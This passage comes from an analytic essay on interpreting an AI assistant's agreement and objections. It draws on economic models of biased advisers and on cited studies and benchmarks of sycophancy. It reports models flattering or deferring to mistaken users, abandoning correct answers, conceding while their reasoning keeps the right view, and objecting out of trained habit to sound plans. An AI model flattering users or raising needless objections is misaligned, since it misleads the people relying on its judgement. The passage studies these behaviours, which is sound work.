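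*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) gives the figures needed for this calculation. Lee gave four small open-weight models multiple-choice questions from MMLU (exam questions) and ARC-Challenge (science questions). After each answer, Lee objected without giving a reason, let the model reply freely up to a maximum number of tokens (words or parts of words), and recorded its final choice. The last column below applies the formula to some of Lee's results.

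| Model and questions | Reply limit | First answers right | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Right after holding firm, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, MMLU | 96 | 54% | 3.9% | 3.3% | 54% |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 66% | 8.4% | 12.3% | 67% |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 66% | 13.6% | 43.2% | 75% |
| OLMo-2-7B, MMLU | 1,024 | 59% | 19.7% | 33.7% | 64% |
| OLMo-2-7B, ARC | 1,024 | 77% | 12.8% | 36.8% | 82% |
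| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 | 86% | 3.6% | 49.6% | 92% |

Persistence is almost no evidence that a model is right when its replies are short. Long replies give it room to find its mistakes, so an answer it keeps is more likely to be right. For Qwen3-4B's long replies on MMLU, keeping an answer has a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. If an assistant reviewing business plans had the same rates, the user who put the chance that she was wrong at 50% after the first objection would now put it at 60%, a much smaller change than the first objection caused.

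Lee was mainly interested in whether a challenge makes a model more accurate overall. It does when the wrong answers it corrects outnumber the right ones it abandons, or

(1 − a)c > ak

which is the same as a < c/(c + k). This is the break-even rule. A model that is already very accurate has more right answers to lose, so a challenge can hurt it even if c is larger than k. OLMo-2-7B on ARC breaks even at 74% and starts at 77%. Lee estimates that the challenge cost it 1.2 points of accuracy, although the uncertainty range includes zero. Its persistence was still informative, since the answers it kept were right at least 82% of the time, while the answers it switched to were right at most 47% of the time. A user can therefore learn something from challenging an assistant even when she shouldn't adopt its revised answer.

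OLMo's results also show why she should look at a reply's final answer rather than its opening concession. The model began about 80% of its long MMLU replies by conceding to the user, but it abandoned only about 20% of its right answers.

Making a model more stubborn doesn't make its persistence more informative. Lee altered Qwen3-4B's internal activity so that it stopped abandoning right answers in a test where it had to answer without reasoning. The share of right answers it abandoned fell from 6.1% to zero, but the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%. Holding firm was weak evidence before the change, when the model was 1.09 times as likely to do it when right as when wrong, and afterwards the ratio was 1.02.

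Other models do worse. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that a Qwen model and a Llama model abandoned right answers 41.8% and 43.1% of the time, but corrected wrong ones only 12.5% and 14.0% of the time. At these rates, persistence could count against an answer. An assistant that was right 80% of the time at first might be right only 73% of the time when it held firm. The true figure could be higher, because the correction rates leave out switches from one wrong answer to another. The Qwen model's persistence would be neutral if it made such switches on about 29% of the questions it first got wrong.

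*Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026) tested larger commercial models on 200 reasoning and mathematics questions, replying "You are wrong!" to each answer. Gemini 3 Pro abandoned 14 right answers and corrected 11 wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also corrected 11, but it abandoned 93. Ignoring switches between wrong answers, Gemini's persistence was evidence that its answer was right if it had answered more than 112 questions correctly at first. Claude would have needed at least 179. The usefulness of this challenge as a test can therefore depend on the assistant.

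UNESCO and University College London presented a test on climate science at COP31 in November 2026. Researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, first with simple disagreement, then with claimed expertise and then with fabricated evidence, and every model abandoned some of those answers (Global Issues, *AI gets climate science right*, 2026). *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (Das, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure.

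When models abandoned a right answer, they did so at the first sign of disagreement about eight times in ten. If they abandoned a third of their right answers in total, they abandoned about a quarter at the first objection and fewer than one in ten of the rest later. So a right answer that survives the first challenge will probably survive later ones. But the researchers challenged only right answers, so the test doesn't measure how often models correct wrong ones. Wrong answers might survive just as well, in which case a model's persistence would not help the user judge whether its answer is right.

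The results also give users little help in choosing an assistant because, as *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) points out, the UNESCO report doesn't break them down by model for this test. Illingworth ran 27 conversations himself, putting three false climate claims to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini under the same three kinds of pressure. None of the assistants changed its answer at the first objection. Claude and Gemini kept calling the claims false throughout, but ChatGPT stopped doing so in five of its nine conversations, four of them after he said he was a climate scientist. The test is too small to rank the assistants, but it suggests that a user who wants to check an assistant's objection should challenge it without inventing credentials, since the assistant may defer to them even when its first answer was right.

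## The view that disagreement can be an empty habit

An objection from a flattering assistant is strong evidence only if the assistant has no reason to object other than having found a problem. Suppose its developer, after complaints about flattery, trained it to push back more, and it now reports a serious flaw in one plan in five regardless of what it knows about the plan. When it says that the user's lunch plan loses money, she can't tell whether it has found a problem or is objecting out of habit.

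### Adding the contrarian rate

The model of random flattery needs one more term. The assistant still agrees regardless of its signal at rate λ, but it now also disagrees regardless of its signal at the contrarian rate, κ. It reports its signal honestly in the remaining 1 − λ − κ of replies, so

P(disagreement | user wrong) = κ + (1 − λ − κ)q

P(disagreement | user right) = κ + (1 − λ − κ)(1 − q)

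Suppose an assistant's signal is right 90% of the time, and the assistant flatters in 60% of its replies and disagrees out of habit in another 20% (κ = 0.2). It disagrees with 38% of wrong claims and 22% of right ones, so its disagreement has a likelihood ratio of about 1.7, compared with 9 without the habit. If a user is 90% sure of her price, an objection from this assistant should lower her confidence to 84%. Without the habit, it would lower her confidence to 50%.

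Even a slight habit of disagreeing makes an objection much weaker evidence that a claim is wrong. Without the habit, this assistant objects to only 4% of right claims, because it flatters most of the time and its signal is usually correct. If it disagrees out of habit 5% of the time (κ = 0.05), it objects to 8.5% of right claims, and the ratio of its objection rate on wrong claims to its rate on right claims falls from 9 to 4.3.

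Flattery now also makes objections weaker evidence. When κ is 0.2, the ratio falls from 3.3 for an assistant that never flatters to 1.7 for one that flatters 60% of the time, because flattery replaces honest objections but not habitual ones.

The table again assumes a signal that is right 90% of the time and a user who starts out 50% sure.

| Sycophancy rate λ | Contrarian rate κ | Ratio of disagreement | Ratio of agreement | Share of replies that disagree | Bits per reply |
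|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 9 | 1.5 | 20% | 0.13 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 40% | 0.08 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 30% | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 9 | 80% | 0.13 |

A developer trying to fix the assistant in the top row might produce the one below it. The new assistant is honest as often as before, but habitual objections have replaced a third of the flattering replies. It disagrees twice as often and looks more balanced. However, the user learns less from it because she can no longer rely on its objections, which were the only reliable replies the first assistant gave.

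The bottom row reverses the pattern in the top row, where constant agreement makes approval weak evidence. When an assistant objects to almost everything, its objections are weak evidence, but its approval is as informative as an honest assistant's.

### Why an adviser might disagree by habit

Economists have studied advisers who slant their advice to protect their reputations. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, gives the example of a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor way to address racism. A racist would also advise against the policy, so she may recommend it to avoid looking like one.

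In Morris's model, the adviser is either honest or biased towards one decision. The decision maker doesn't know which, and he revises his opinion of the adviser after seeing the advice and how things turned out. Suppose the user thinks her assistant is equally likely to be honest, with a signal that is right 90% of the time, or a flatterer that approves every plan. Her opinion of it then changes as follows:

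| Assistant's verdict | How the plan turns out | Chance that the assistant is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Approves | Sound | 47% |
| Approves | Flawed | 9% |
| Objects | Sound or flawed | 100% |

Approving a sound plan lowers the assistant's reputation somewhat, because a flatterer approves all sound plans and an honest assistant approves only 90% of them. An objection, even a mistaken one, proves that the assistant isn't a flatterer. If the assistant cared enough about its reputation, it would object to plans it thought were sound.

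Morris proves that when future advice matters enough compared with the current decision, advisers convey no information. Honest advisers avoid the message that would make them look biased so often that their advice conveys little, and biased advisers then have little reason to send that message either. A weaker concern for reputation can help, because it sometimes makes a biased adviser report honestly.

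The result depends on the decision maker suspecting bias in only one direction. If he thinks the adviser is equally likely to be biased in either direction, there is an equilibrium in which honest advisers tell the truth, at least when there are only two possible signals. By analogy, a developer would gain less from an assistant that objects out of habit if users worried about contrarian assistants as much as flattering ones.

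An adviser may instead want to look well informed, which usually discourages disagreement. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) studies an expert whose reputation depends on whether her reports prove correct. In the paper's simplest example, she doesn't know how able she is and gains equally from any correct report, so she reports whatever is most likely to be true. If users are right 95% of the time and her signal is right 90% of the time, a signal against the user still leaves a 68% chance that the user is right, so she agrees. Disagreement is credible in this example only if her signal is at least as reliable as the user.

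The results change when experts know their own ability. Suppose able experts have signals that are right 98% of the time, less able experts have signals that are right 80% of the time, and users are still right 95% of the time. When an able expert's signal contradicts the user, the user has only a 28% chance of being right, so the expert should object. When a less able expert's signal contradicts the user, the user has an 83% chance of being right, so the expert should agree. But if only able experts object, objecting makes an expert look able, so in the most informative equilibrium less able experts sometimes object too.

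This makes disagreement weaker evidence than it would be if every expert were able, but it is still evidence, because even the less able experts object only when their signal is against the user. Avery and Chevalier (1999), in *Herding over the career*, find a similar reversal among managers, who follow the herd when they have no private information about their own ability and go against it too often when they have enough.

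Competition can also encourage contradiction. Effinger and Polborn (2001), in *Herding and anti-herding*, consider an expert who speaks after another expert and is most valuable if he is the only smart one. If that value is high enough, he has a reason to contradict his predecessor. This requires some link between the experts' signals beyond the truth itself. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that without such a link, concern about relative reputation makes no difference under standard assumptions about payoffs. Levy (2004), in *Anti-herding and strategic consultation*, finds that decision makers who care about their reputations contradict other people's recommendations too often. Levy's result is about people who receive advice, so it may apply less to an AI assistant than to a user who rejects the assistant's advice to look independent.

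None of this work is about language models, and a model may have no concern for its reputation. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) told recent OpenAI and Anthropic models either that the user would see their answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false belief shifted the models' answers by similar amounts in both cases. The experiment measured deference, so it is only indirect evidence about habitual objections, but it gives no sign that the models were performing for an audience.

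The developer does have a reputation, and training can give its model habits that protect that reputation. If a developer markets its assistant as "not sycophantic", critics will look for examples of flattery to share, but an unfair objection to a sound plan will look like rigour. Like Morris's honest adviser, the developer then has an incentive to protect its reputation even if the advice gets worse. A benchmark that tests only whether models give in to mistaken users also rewards needless disagreement, since a model that rejected every suggestion would get a perfect score.

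Rewarding a model for correct verdicts would be closer to Ottaviani and Sørensen's case. If most users in the training data were right, the model could learn to agree with users even when its own signal contradicted them. Effinger and Polborn's competing experts resemble two assistants that review the same plan for a rater who reads the reviews side by side. If the rater prefers the assistant that finds a fault the other missed, training will reward finding faults, serious or not.

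### Over-correction in trained models

Models trained to resist mistaken users often resist correct ones too. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,000 questions that models had answered incorrectly. When a hesitant user suggested the correct answer, models fine-tuned on synthetic data that encouraged them to disagree with incorrect users accepted it in 35.2% of cases (LLaMA2-7B), 27.4% (Mistral-7B) and 46.7% (Qwen2.5-7B).

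Beigi and colleagues don't report how often the untreated models accepted corrections, so the effect of the fine-tuning is uncertain. The closest comparison is with models they prompted to reason step by step, which accepted 60.9% to 75.2% of corrections. Beigi and colleagues also designed a training method to improve the models' reasoning. Models trained this way accepted about as many corrections, 64.8% to 79.6%, so over-correction is not inevitable.

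The fine-tuned models were not reliably independent either. When a user's question contained a factual error, the fine-tuned Mistral model answered truthfully 23.8% of the time, up from 8.1% before fine-tuning but well below the 48.4% it achieved with no misleading user. The same model could therefore follow a user's mistakes and also reject her corrections.

These results don't measure κ. Each model had already answered the question incorrectly, so it may have rejected the correction because it was reporting a mistaken signal. To measure a contrarian habit, researchers would need to take questions the model answers correctly, have the user give the same answer, and count how often the model objects. Beigi and colleagues may instead have found stubbornness. A stubborn assistant's first objection can be good evidence, but if the user replies with a signed courier contract that brings her costs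 down to $9, the assistant may keep objecting even though its reason no longer holds.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can be trained to give in less without becoming stubborn. It used four small open-weight models and four question sets covering common misconceptions, obscure facts, fact-checking and arithmetic reasoning. When a model's first answer was right, a simulated user suggested a wrong one and asked "Are you sure?" When the first answer was wrong, the model received a reference note supporting the right one. Before the anti-sycophancy training, Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 70.5% of its right answers under pressure, averaged over the four sets, and corrected 60.7% of its wrong ones after reading the note. Qwen3-8B abandoned only 17.1% and corrected 53.7%.

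Ma and colleagues then trained the models on pairs of better and worse replies. One version of the training taught them only to resist pressure, and another also taught them to accept evidence. The table gives the changes for Llama-3.1, in percentage points.

| Questions | Pressure training: giving in | Pressure training: updating on the note | Joint training: giving in | Joint training: updating on the note |
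|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Obscure facts (PopQA) | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Fact-checking (EX-FEVER) | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Arithmetic reasoning (AQuA) | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

Pressure training made the model give in less often in 12 of the 16 combinations of four models and four question sets. In nine of those 12, the model also became less willing to update on the reference note or on the same note presented as the user's own claim. The four failures were all with Qwen3, which gave in more often on every question set after training. Joint training did better, improving both resistance and at least one measure of updating in 10 of the 16 combinations.

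The PopQA result shows what selective training could do for a user. Imagine that users who are wrong can only insist, while users who are right can produce a note. Combining Llama-3.1's starting rates with the changes in the table, the trained model would stand by its answer against about 82% of the wrong users and at most 23% of the right ones. Its persistence would have a likelihood ratio of at least 3.6, compared with at least 1.2 before training. On fact-checking questions, it would stand by its answer against 42% of wrong users and up to 74% of right ones, so its persistence could even be evidence that the user was right. (These figures are rough, because the starting rates and the changes come from different questions.)

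Ma and colleagues also tried *steering*, which changes a model's internal activity while it answers and needs no retraining. They tested 36 settings on TruthfulQA, the only dataset they used for this, looking for ones that improved both measures of updating without making the model give in more. Five settings qualified, and 10 did after they adjusted the steering to separate giving in from updating. In the best case, which came without this adjustment, a Gemma model gave in 10.3 points less often and updated 6.2 points more often on the reference note.

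Larger models show a similar pattern. Shapira and colleagues tested whether models adopted an answer that contradicted their own when either the user or an apparently reliable source, such as a textbook, suggested it. The suggestion was right in half the cases. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and the source's 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Opus seems much less sycophantic than Sonnet if only the user's suggestions are counted, but it was also much less likely to adopt an answer from a textbook.

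Prompts against sycophancy had the same side effect, although they mentioned only the user. The more they reduced a model's deference to the user, the more they reduced its use of reliable sources, with a correlation of 0.87 among the larger commercial models.

To find out why, Shapira and colleagues removed 1,000 of the billions of weights in each of two small models, choosing them using only examples of sycophancy. The models became less sycophantic and kept most of their general abilities, but they also accepted fewer correct answers from experts, reference works and tools. Sycophancy and useful updating therefore seem to depend on some of the same weights. Shapira and colleagues found no intervention that separated the two, but Ma and colleagues' better results suggest that separating them is possible, at least for small models on some kinds of question.

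Both studies show that developers can easily make an assistant less responsive to good evidence while trying to make it less sycophantic. It is still unclear whether these efforts also make the assistant object to claims it has no reason to doubt.

### Asking an assistant to disagree

A user can create a contrarian habit herself by typing "challenge me". If the assistant obeys, it will object whether or not her plan is sound, so κ is 1 and she learns nothing from the fact that it objected.

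People have long appointed devil's advocates for the same purpose. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared them with sincere dissenters in two papers published in 2001. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, groups discussed a problem with either a sincere dissenter or a member whom the experimenters had assigned to argue the minority view. Sincere dissent led the other members to produce more and better solutions than a devil's advocate did, even when the group knew that the devil's advocate believed the position he was defending. This suggests that playing a role weakens an argument's effect even if the speaker believes it.

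*Improving decision making by means of dissent* also found that people who faced a devil's advocate tended to think of more arguments for their original position, while those who faced a sincere dissenter thought about both sides. A user who asks an assistant to challenge her lunch plan might react like those who faced the devil's advocate. She could answer each objection, feel that the plan had survived a serious test and become more confident in it. This is an inference, since Nemeth and colleagues studied people arguing face to face, and a user may not see an assistant's unrequested objections as sincere either.

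The best reply is that the user can learn from the assistant's arguments even when its decision to disagree carries no information. She can check the claim that every delivery loses money, and then it doesn't matter whether the assistant believed the objection or produced it on request.

The quality of the objections can also be evidence. Suppose an assistant told to attack a plan finds a serious problem that survives checking in 60% of flawed plans and 5% of sound ones. If the user starts with a 20% estimate that her plan is flawed, finding such a problem has a likelihood ratio of 12 and should raise her estimate to 75%. If the assistant tries hard and finds only quibbles, her estimate should fall to about 10%. An instruction to object can therefore make the assistant more useful by getting it to look for problems it would otherwise have left out.

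This works much less well for objections she can't check. An assistant can warn almost any lunch business that offices might not pay $12, and the warning will be just as fluent whether the risk is large or small. She could give the assistant the same instruction for a plan she knows is sound and see whether its objections sound just as serious.

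## The view that a trained model should be measured, not treated as a player

A user can learn something about an assistant's objections by trying it on a plan she knows is sound, without any theory of what it wants. On the fourth view, this is the right approach in general, because an assistant is more like a medical test than a biased adviser. People learn to interpret a test by finding out how often it gives each result.

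In the Crawford–Sobel model, the sender chooses each message by predicting what the receiver will conclude from it. If the receiver starts to discount praise, the sender's best messages change. A deployed assistant doesn't adjust in this way. Its *weights*, the numbers set by training, stay the same until the developer changes them, so a given input always produces the same probabilities for each possible reply. If a user privately decides to believe only half the praise she reads, that decision doesn't affect the next reply. If she types her suspicions into the chat, the reply may change, but only because the same weights are processing a new input. The rates at which the assistant objects to flawed plans and to sound ones are therefore measurable.

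A fixed rule can still be strategic. A chess program anticipates its opponent's moves when choosing its own, even though its code doesn't change during the game. An assistant might likewise reason about how a user will interpret its praise. So this view also needs evidence that assistants don't behave like the senders in the theory.

### Commitment to a rule the user can't see

Economists have a theory of senders who follow a fixed rule. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge thinks there is a 30% chance of guilt, and she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. If the prosecutor can offer only cheap talk, she ignores him and always acquits.

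Now suppose he must choose an investigation in advance and report its full result. His best choice incriminates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of innocent ones. These two incriminated groups each make up 30% of all defendants (3/7 of 70% is 30%), so an incriminating result leaves the judge exactly 50% sure of guilt, and she convicts. She convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that only 30% are guilty and knows why he chose this investigation.

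The example carries over to an AI assistant judging the lunch plan. Suppose the user thinks her plan has a 30% chance of being sound and will launch if that rises to 50%. A developer who wanted her to launch and could fix the assistant's policy in advance would have it approve every sound plan and 3/7 of the flawed ones. This assistant is the random flatterer from earlier, with a perfect signal and λ = 3/7. If λ were 0.5, approval would raise her estimate to only 46%, and she wouldn't launch.

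An objection from this assistant proves that the plan is flawed. Kamenica and Gentzkow show more generally that, under optimal persuasion, a receiver who takes the action the sender likes least is certain that it is the right one. The sender has no reason to send a discouraging message when an encouraging one would be true.

Commitment usually benefits the sender. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) calculates the share of all possible combinations of sender and receiver preferences for which it doesn't. With many possible states, that share is about one in four if the receiver has two actions to choose from and, by the same formula, about one in 27 if she has three.

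Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the receiver observes the rule and that the sender can't distort or conceal the result afterwards. Little (2023), reviewing formal models of persuasion, also considers only targets who understand the speaker's strategy. An assistant's rule stays fixed for a while, but the user can't see it and so doesn't understand the assistant's strategy.

Suppose the user believes that λ is 3/7 and acts on the assistant's approval. A developer who wants launches can secretly raise λ to 1, and she will launch every plan. If she foresees this, she ignores approval, and the exchange is cheap talk again. A fixed rule therefore gives the assistant's approval no credibility with a suspicious user until someone measures the rule and tells her the result.

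The developer may also change the rule after announcing it. In a laboratory game in Frechette (2017), the sender announces a rule for reporting the colour of a ball, then sees the ball and can revise what to report without the receiver knowing. The message follows the announced rule with probability ρ and the revised choice otherwise.

In the lunch plan example, ρ is the chance that the announced rule is still in force. A developer who revised the rule would have the assistant approve everything, so even if the announced rule is perfectly honest, a flawed plan gets approval with probability 1 − ρ. The user will launch only if this probability is at most 3/7, so approval can persuade her only if she puts ρ at 4/7 (about 57%) or higher.

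An objection still proves a flaw however small ρ is, because only the announced rule produces objections. This changes if the developer might instead revise the rule by training the assistant to object more.

Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024) find that persuasion results are robust to small doubts about the sender's commitment when the sender's equilibrium payoff is unique, which they show is typical in several kinds of model. But users of commercial assistants have more than small doubts. OpenAI released a flattering GPT-4o update and withdrew it within days, and few users could have said which version had praised their plans.

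### Language models in the Crawford–Sobel game

Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested whether language models behave like the theory's senders. They gave each model ω, b and the payoff rules from the earlier rating example, in which the sender wants a rating of ω + b. Each model then sent one short message.

The original plan was for 12,000 calls, covering four models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B), five biases (0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12), 200 states and three prompts. One prompt was neutral, one told the model to maximise its own payoff, and one told it that honest communication was important. Hasani Balyani and colleagues later added four reasoning models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3) and more prompts, bringing the total to 39,569 calls.

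To score the messages, they fitted a statistical decoder that estimated ω from their text. They divided the scale into 20 equal bins and calculated how much the decoder's estimate revealed about which bin ω was in. A score of 1 means the estimate always identified the bin, and 0 means it revealed nothing. The table compares the models' average scores with those of the most informative equilibrium. It excludes Llama, which broke the format rules in 16.4% of its messages.

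| Bias b | Models' score | Equilibrium score | Ratio | Squared error, message taken literally | Squared error, equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.960 | 0.529 | 1.8 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 |
| 0.04 | 0.907 | 0.327 | 2.8 | 0.0016 | 0.0132 |
| 0.08 | 0.852 | 0.221 | 3.9 | 0.0064 | 0.0263 |
| 0.12 | 0.815 | 0.183 | 4.5 | 0.0144 | 0.0352 |

The models' reports became less informative as the bias grew, as the theory predicts, but they conveyed 1.8 to 4.5 times as much information as the equilibrium allows. A report was usually the true value plus the bias. At b = 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of ω + b. The results were almost the same with the honest prompt and the payoff-maximising prompt.

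A receiver who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the truth. Even a credulous receiver who took ω + 0.12 at face value would have a squared error of 0.0144, less than half that of a rational receiver in the equilibrium. The last two columns of the table show that this holds at every positive bias.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues then told each model that the equilibrium divides the scale into intervals, and how many, but not where the boundaries lay. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias, GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 in 20% to 64%. The four models from the original plan almost never gave a correct interval.

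To test whether the models were just recalling a textbook formula for whatever number they received, Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave them a number two higher than the true one, for which no equilibrium exists. Gemini ignored the instruction and stated the true equilibrium's intervals in 9% to 35% of its messages. The other models did so in at most 2% of theirs, so only Gemini showed clear signs of having worked out the answer.

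Some models can play the equilibrium when someone describes it to them, but none did so unprompted. This supports the fixed-rule view less strongly than it seems to, because the decoder had already adapted to each model's way of writing, so playing the equilibrium would have increased the model's loss. At b = 0.12, a model that revealed everything had a loss of 0.0144, while one that sent the two equilibrium messages would have had a loss of 0.0496. The hint raised the model's own loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. The experiment can't show what these models would do when being vague would reduce their loss. People also reveal more than the equilibrium predicts in laboratory versions of the game, so over-revelation doesn't distinguish a trained model from a human player.

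### How a decoding error reversed a result

The first analysis of the hinted messages reached the wrong conclusion because the decoder used only the first number in each message. It read "Interval 7" as 7 and "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" as 0.51, and placed both on the same scale. At b = 0.01, GPT-5.5 had written out the exact equilibrium intervals in 80% of its messages, but the decoder treated it as a sender with only two messages and gave it a score of 0.17. After Hasani Balyani and colleagues fitted a separate reading for each type of message, GPT-5.5 had six distinguishable messages and a score of 0.54, close to the equilibrium's 0.53.

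The second error they found was that the method for counting intervals could never report more than two. They corrected both errors and added a check that searched the text for correct intervals, without statistical fitting.

The episode counts against the view that measurement avoids the difficulties of theory, because a measurement of informativeness always depends on how someone reads the messages. Another decoder compared the general meaning of messages but couldn't recover numerical values, so messages that revealed nearly everything looked almost like babbling. A user who doesn't know how her assistant phrases its doubts may make a similar mistake.

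### When exaggeration still reveals the truth

Stating the truth plus the bias isn't an equilibrium of the cheap-talk game, as the earlier example showed. It can be one if lying is costly, as in the model that Navin Kartik analysed in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009). Suppose the assistant states a rating m and dislikes misstating the truth:

assistant's loss = (a − ω − b)² + k(m − ω)²

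Here k is how much it minds lying. Suppose it always adds c to the truth and the user always subtracts c. If it raises its message a little further, the user's rating moves closer to ω + b, which reduces its loss at a rate of 2b. But the lie also grows, which increases its loss at a rate of 2kc. These effects balance when

c = b/k

With b = 0.12 and k = 2, the assistant adds 0.06, and the user subtracts 0.06 and learns the exact truth. The assistant keeps exaggerating even though it fools nobody, because she would subtract 0.06 from an accurate number too and underrate the plan. This simple solution works only if the scale has no ends. If the scale stops at 1, the assistant has no room to exaggerate the best plans. Kartik finds that senders at the top of the scale then cluster on the highest messages, while those lower down still reveal the truth.

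The formula gives the models' behaviour, c = b, when k = 1. A simpler explanation than a cost of lying acquired in training is that the models stated the action they wanted the receiver to take. A cost of lying would explain the results only if every model had the same k, which would be quite a coincidence. A prompt that stressed honesty should also have raised k and reduced the exaggeration, but it had a negligible effect.

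### What an explicit bias leaves out

We can learn little from the game about flattery that a model picks up in training. The game's instructions stated the bias as a number, but nobody tells an assistant to want a lunch plan's rating to be 0.12 too high. If preference training has given the assistant such a tendency, it is part of how the assistant habitually replies, and the assistant may be unable to report it. The user then can't correct the rating, because nobody knows the size of the bias.

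The game also gave the model the true state to six decimal places and included no user with an opinion to contradict. An assistant reviewing a lunch plan has to judge the plan knowing that the user likes it, and her enthusiasm may influence the judgement itself.

Good behaviour in the game doesn't guarantee good behaviour with users. Claude Sonnet 5, one of the eight models, was also the model that usually adopted the user's answer over its own in Shapira and colleagues' experiment. A model can report ω faithfully when ω is in its instructions and still defer when a person disagrees with it.

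### The Pander Score

The Pander Score, a benchmark with results from August 2026, measures deference directly, without assigning the model a payoff. It records how much a model's expressed belief in a claim shifts with the user's apparent belief. It uses 349 propositions from seven areas: contested social science, natural science, history, morality, nutrition and health, the paranormal, and politics.

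Two language models wrote about 32 prompts for each proposition, in the voices of sceptical, neutral and believing users. Two judge models then estimated how likely each user seemed to think the proposition was, and how likely the tested model's reply implied it was. The researchers excluded prompts that contained substantive new evidence, since a model should respond to evidence. They also excluded prompts for which the truth hardly mattered, such as requests for one-sided debating points. For each proposition they fitted a line:

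log-odds of the model's expressed belief = α + β × log-odds of the user's apparent belief

The score is 100 times the average slope β. A model that ignores the user's opinion scores 0, and one that matches every change in that opinion scores 100. The researchers tested 18 models and scored them separately on conversational prompts, where the user mostly wants an answer, and on instructions, where the user assigns a task. The table shows scores for seven of the newer models.

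| Model | Conversation | Task |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | +28 | +70 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +16 | +65 |
| Grok 4.6 | +14 | +34 |
| Kimi K3 | +7 | +24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +7 | +18 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | +5 | +17 |
| Claude Fable 5 | +1 | +19 |

For example, suppose a model would rate a claim at 50% for a neutral user. If the user's apparent belief rises from 20% to 80%, GLM-5.2's expressed belief rises from about 40% to 60% in conversation and from about 27% to 73% when it has a task. Claude Fable 5's expressed belief hardly changes in conversation, but it rises from about 43% to 57% when it has a task.

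All 18 models scored higher on tasks, so the user with the lunch plan should expect more resistance if she asks whether $9.50 covers her costs than if she asks for a flyer announcing her profitable new business. A model can still object while completing a task. When asked for a sign with an exaggerated health claim, Grok 4.6 repeated the exaggerated number, while Claude Fable 5 wrote the sign with a corrected number.

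The ranking is more reliable than the scores themselves. Replacing the judge models never reversed a statistically significant difference in conversation, but one judge used alone gave task scores 6 to 34 points higher than the other did. Claude Fable 5 returned no text for 978 of the 11,172 prompts, far more than any other model. This doesn't seem to explain its low score, since the order of the leading models hardly changed when the researchers used only the prompts that all of them had answered.

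The benchmark also covers only first replies. In *Measuring LLM Sycophancy under Sustained Multi-Turn Pressure* (Huang, 2026), a language model played a mistaken user who adapted its arguments for up to 25 turns. All seven models tested gave in more often as the conversation went on, and an adaptive user exposed more failures than a prepared script. A fixed rule takes the whole conversation as its input, so a rate measured on the first reply may not apply to the tenth.

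Huang also found that when a model's reply conceded, its written reasoning often still contained the correct position, and suggests that the model chooses to please the user. On the measurement view, it is enough to know that the reply leaves out information the model has, whether or not the model chose to leave it out.

### Why a score of zero is not enough

A Pander Score of zero means that a model's expressed belief doesn't depend, on average, on the user's. It doesn't mean that the belief is correct. Three very different assistants could all score about zero:

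- One reports a signal that is right 90% of the time. Its disagreement has a likelihood ratio of 9.
- One reports a signal that is no better than a coin toss. Its disagreement has a ratio of 1.
- One has the good signal but flatters 30% of the time and contradicts another 30% of the time. The two habits cancel out in the average, but its disagreement has a ratio of only 1.9.

Something like the third case may explain Claude Fable 5's score. By topic, it scored +17 on moral claims and +11 on the paranormal, but −8 on contested social science and −6 on nutrition and health. The negative scores mean that the model leaned slightly away from the user's view. With about 50 propositions per topic, some of this variation could be chance, but an average near zero doesn't show that the model is indifferent to the user's view on every topic.

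A model can also disagree with users because of its own bias. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) measures a model's positions on contested topics as well as its sycophancy, because positions the model doesn't disclose can influence users' decisions. An assistant with a fixed bias against food businesses would object to the lunch plan whether or not the user liked it.

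A user most needs to know how often people are wrong on a given topic when the assistant tells them so. This depends on the rate at which the assistant objects to wrong claims, d, the rate at which it objects to right ones, f, and how often users are wrong about that topic. With the rates from the first lunch-plan example (60% and 10%), its objections are correct 86% of the time on a topic where half of all claims are wrong, but only 40% of the time on a topic where a tenth are. Because this percentage changes with the topic even when d and f stay the same, anyone publishing the assistant's record should give all three figures. A user who is unusually well or badly informed could then recalculate the percentage using her own odds of being wrong.

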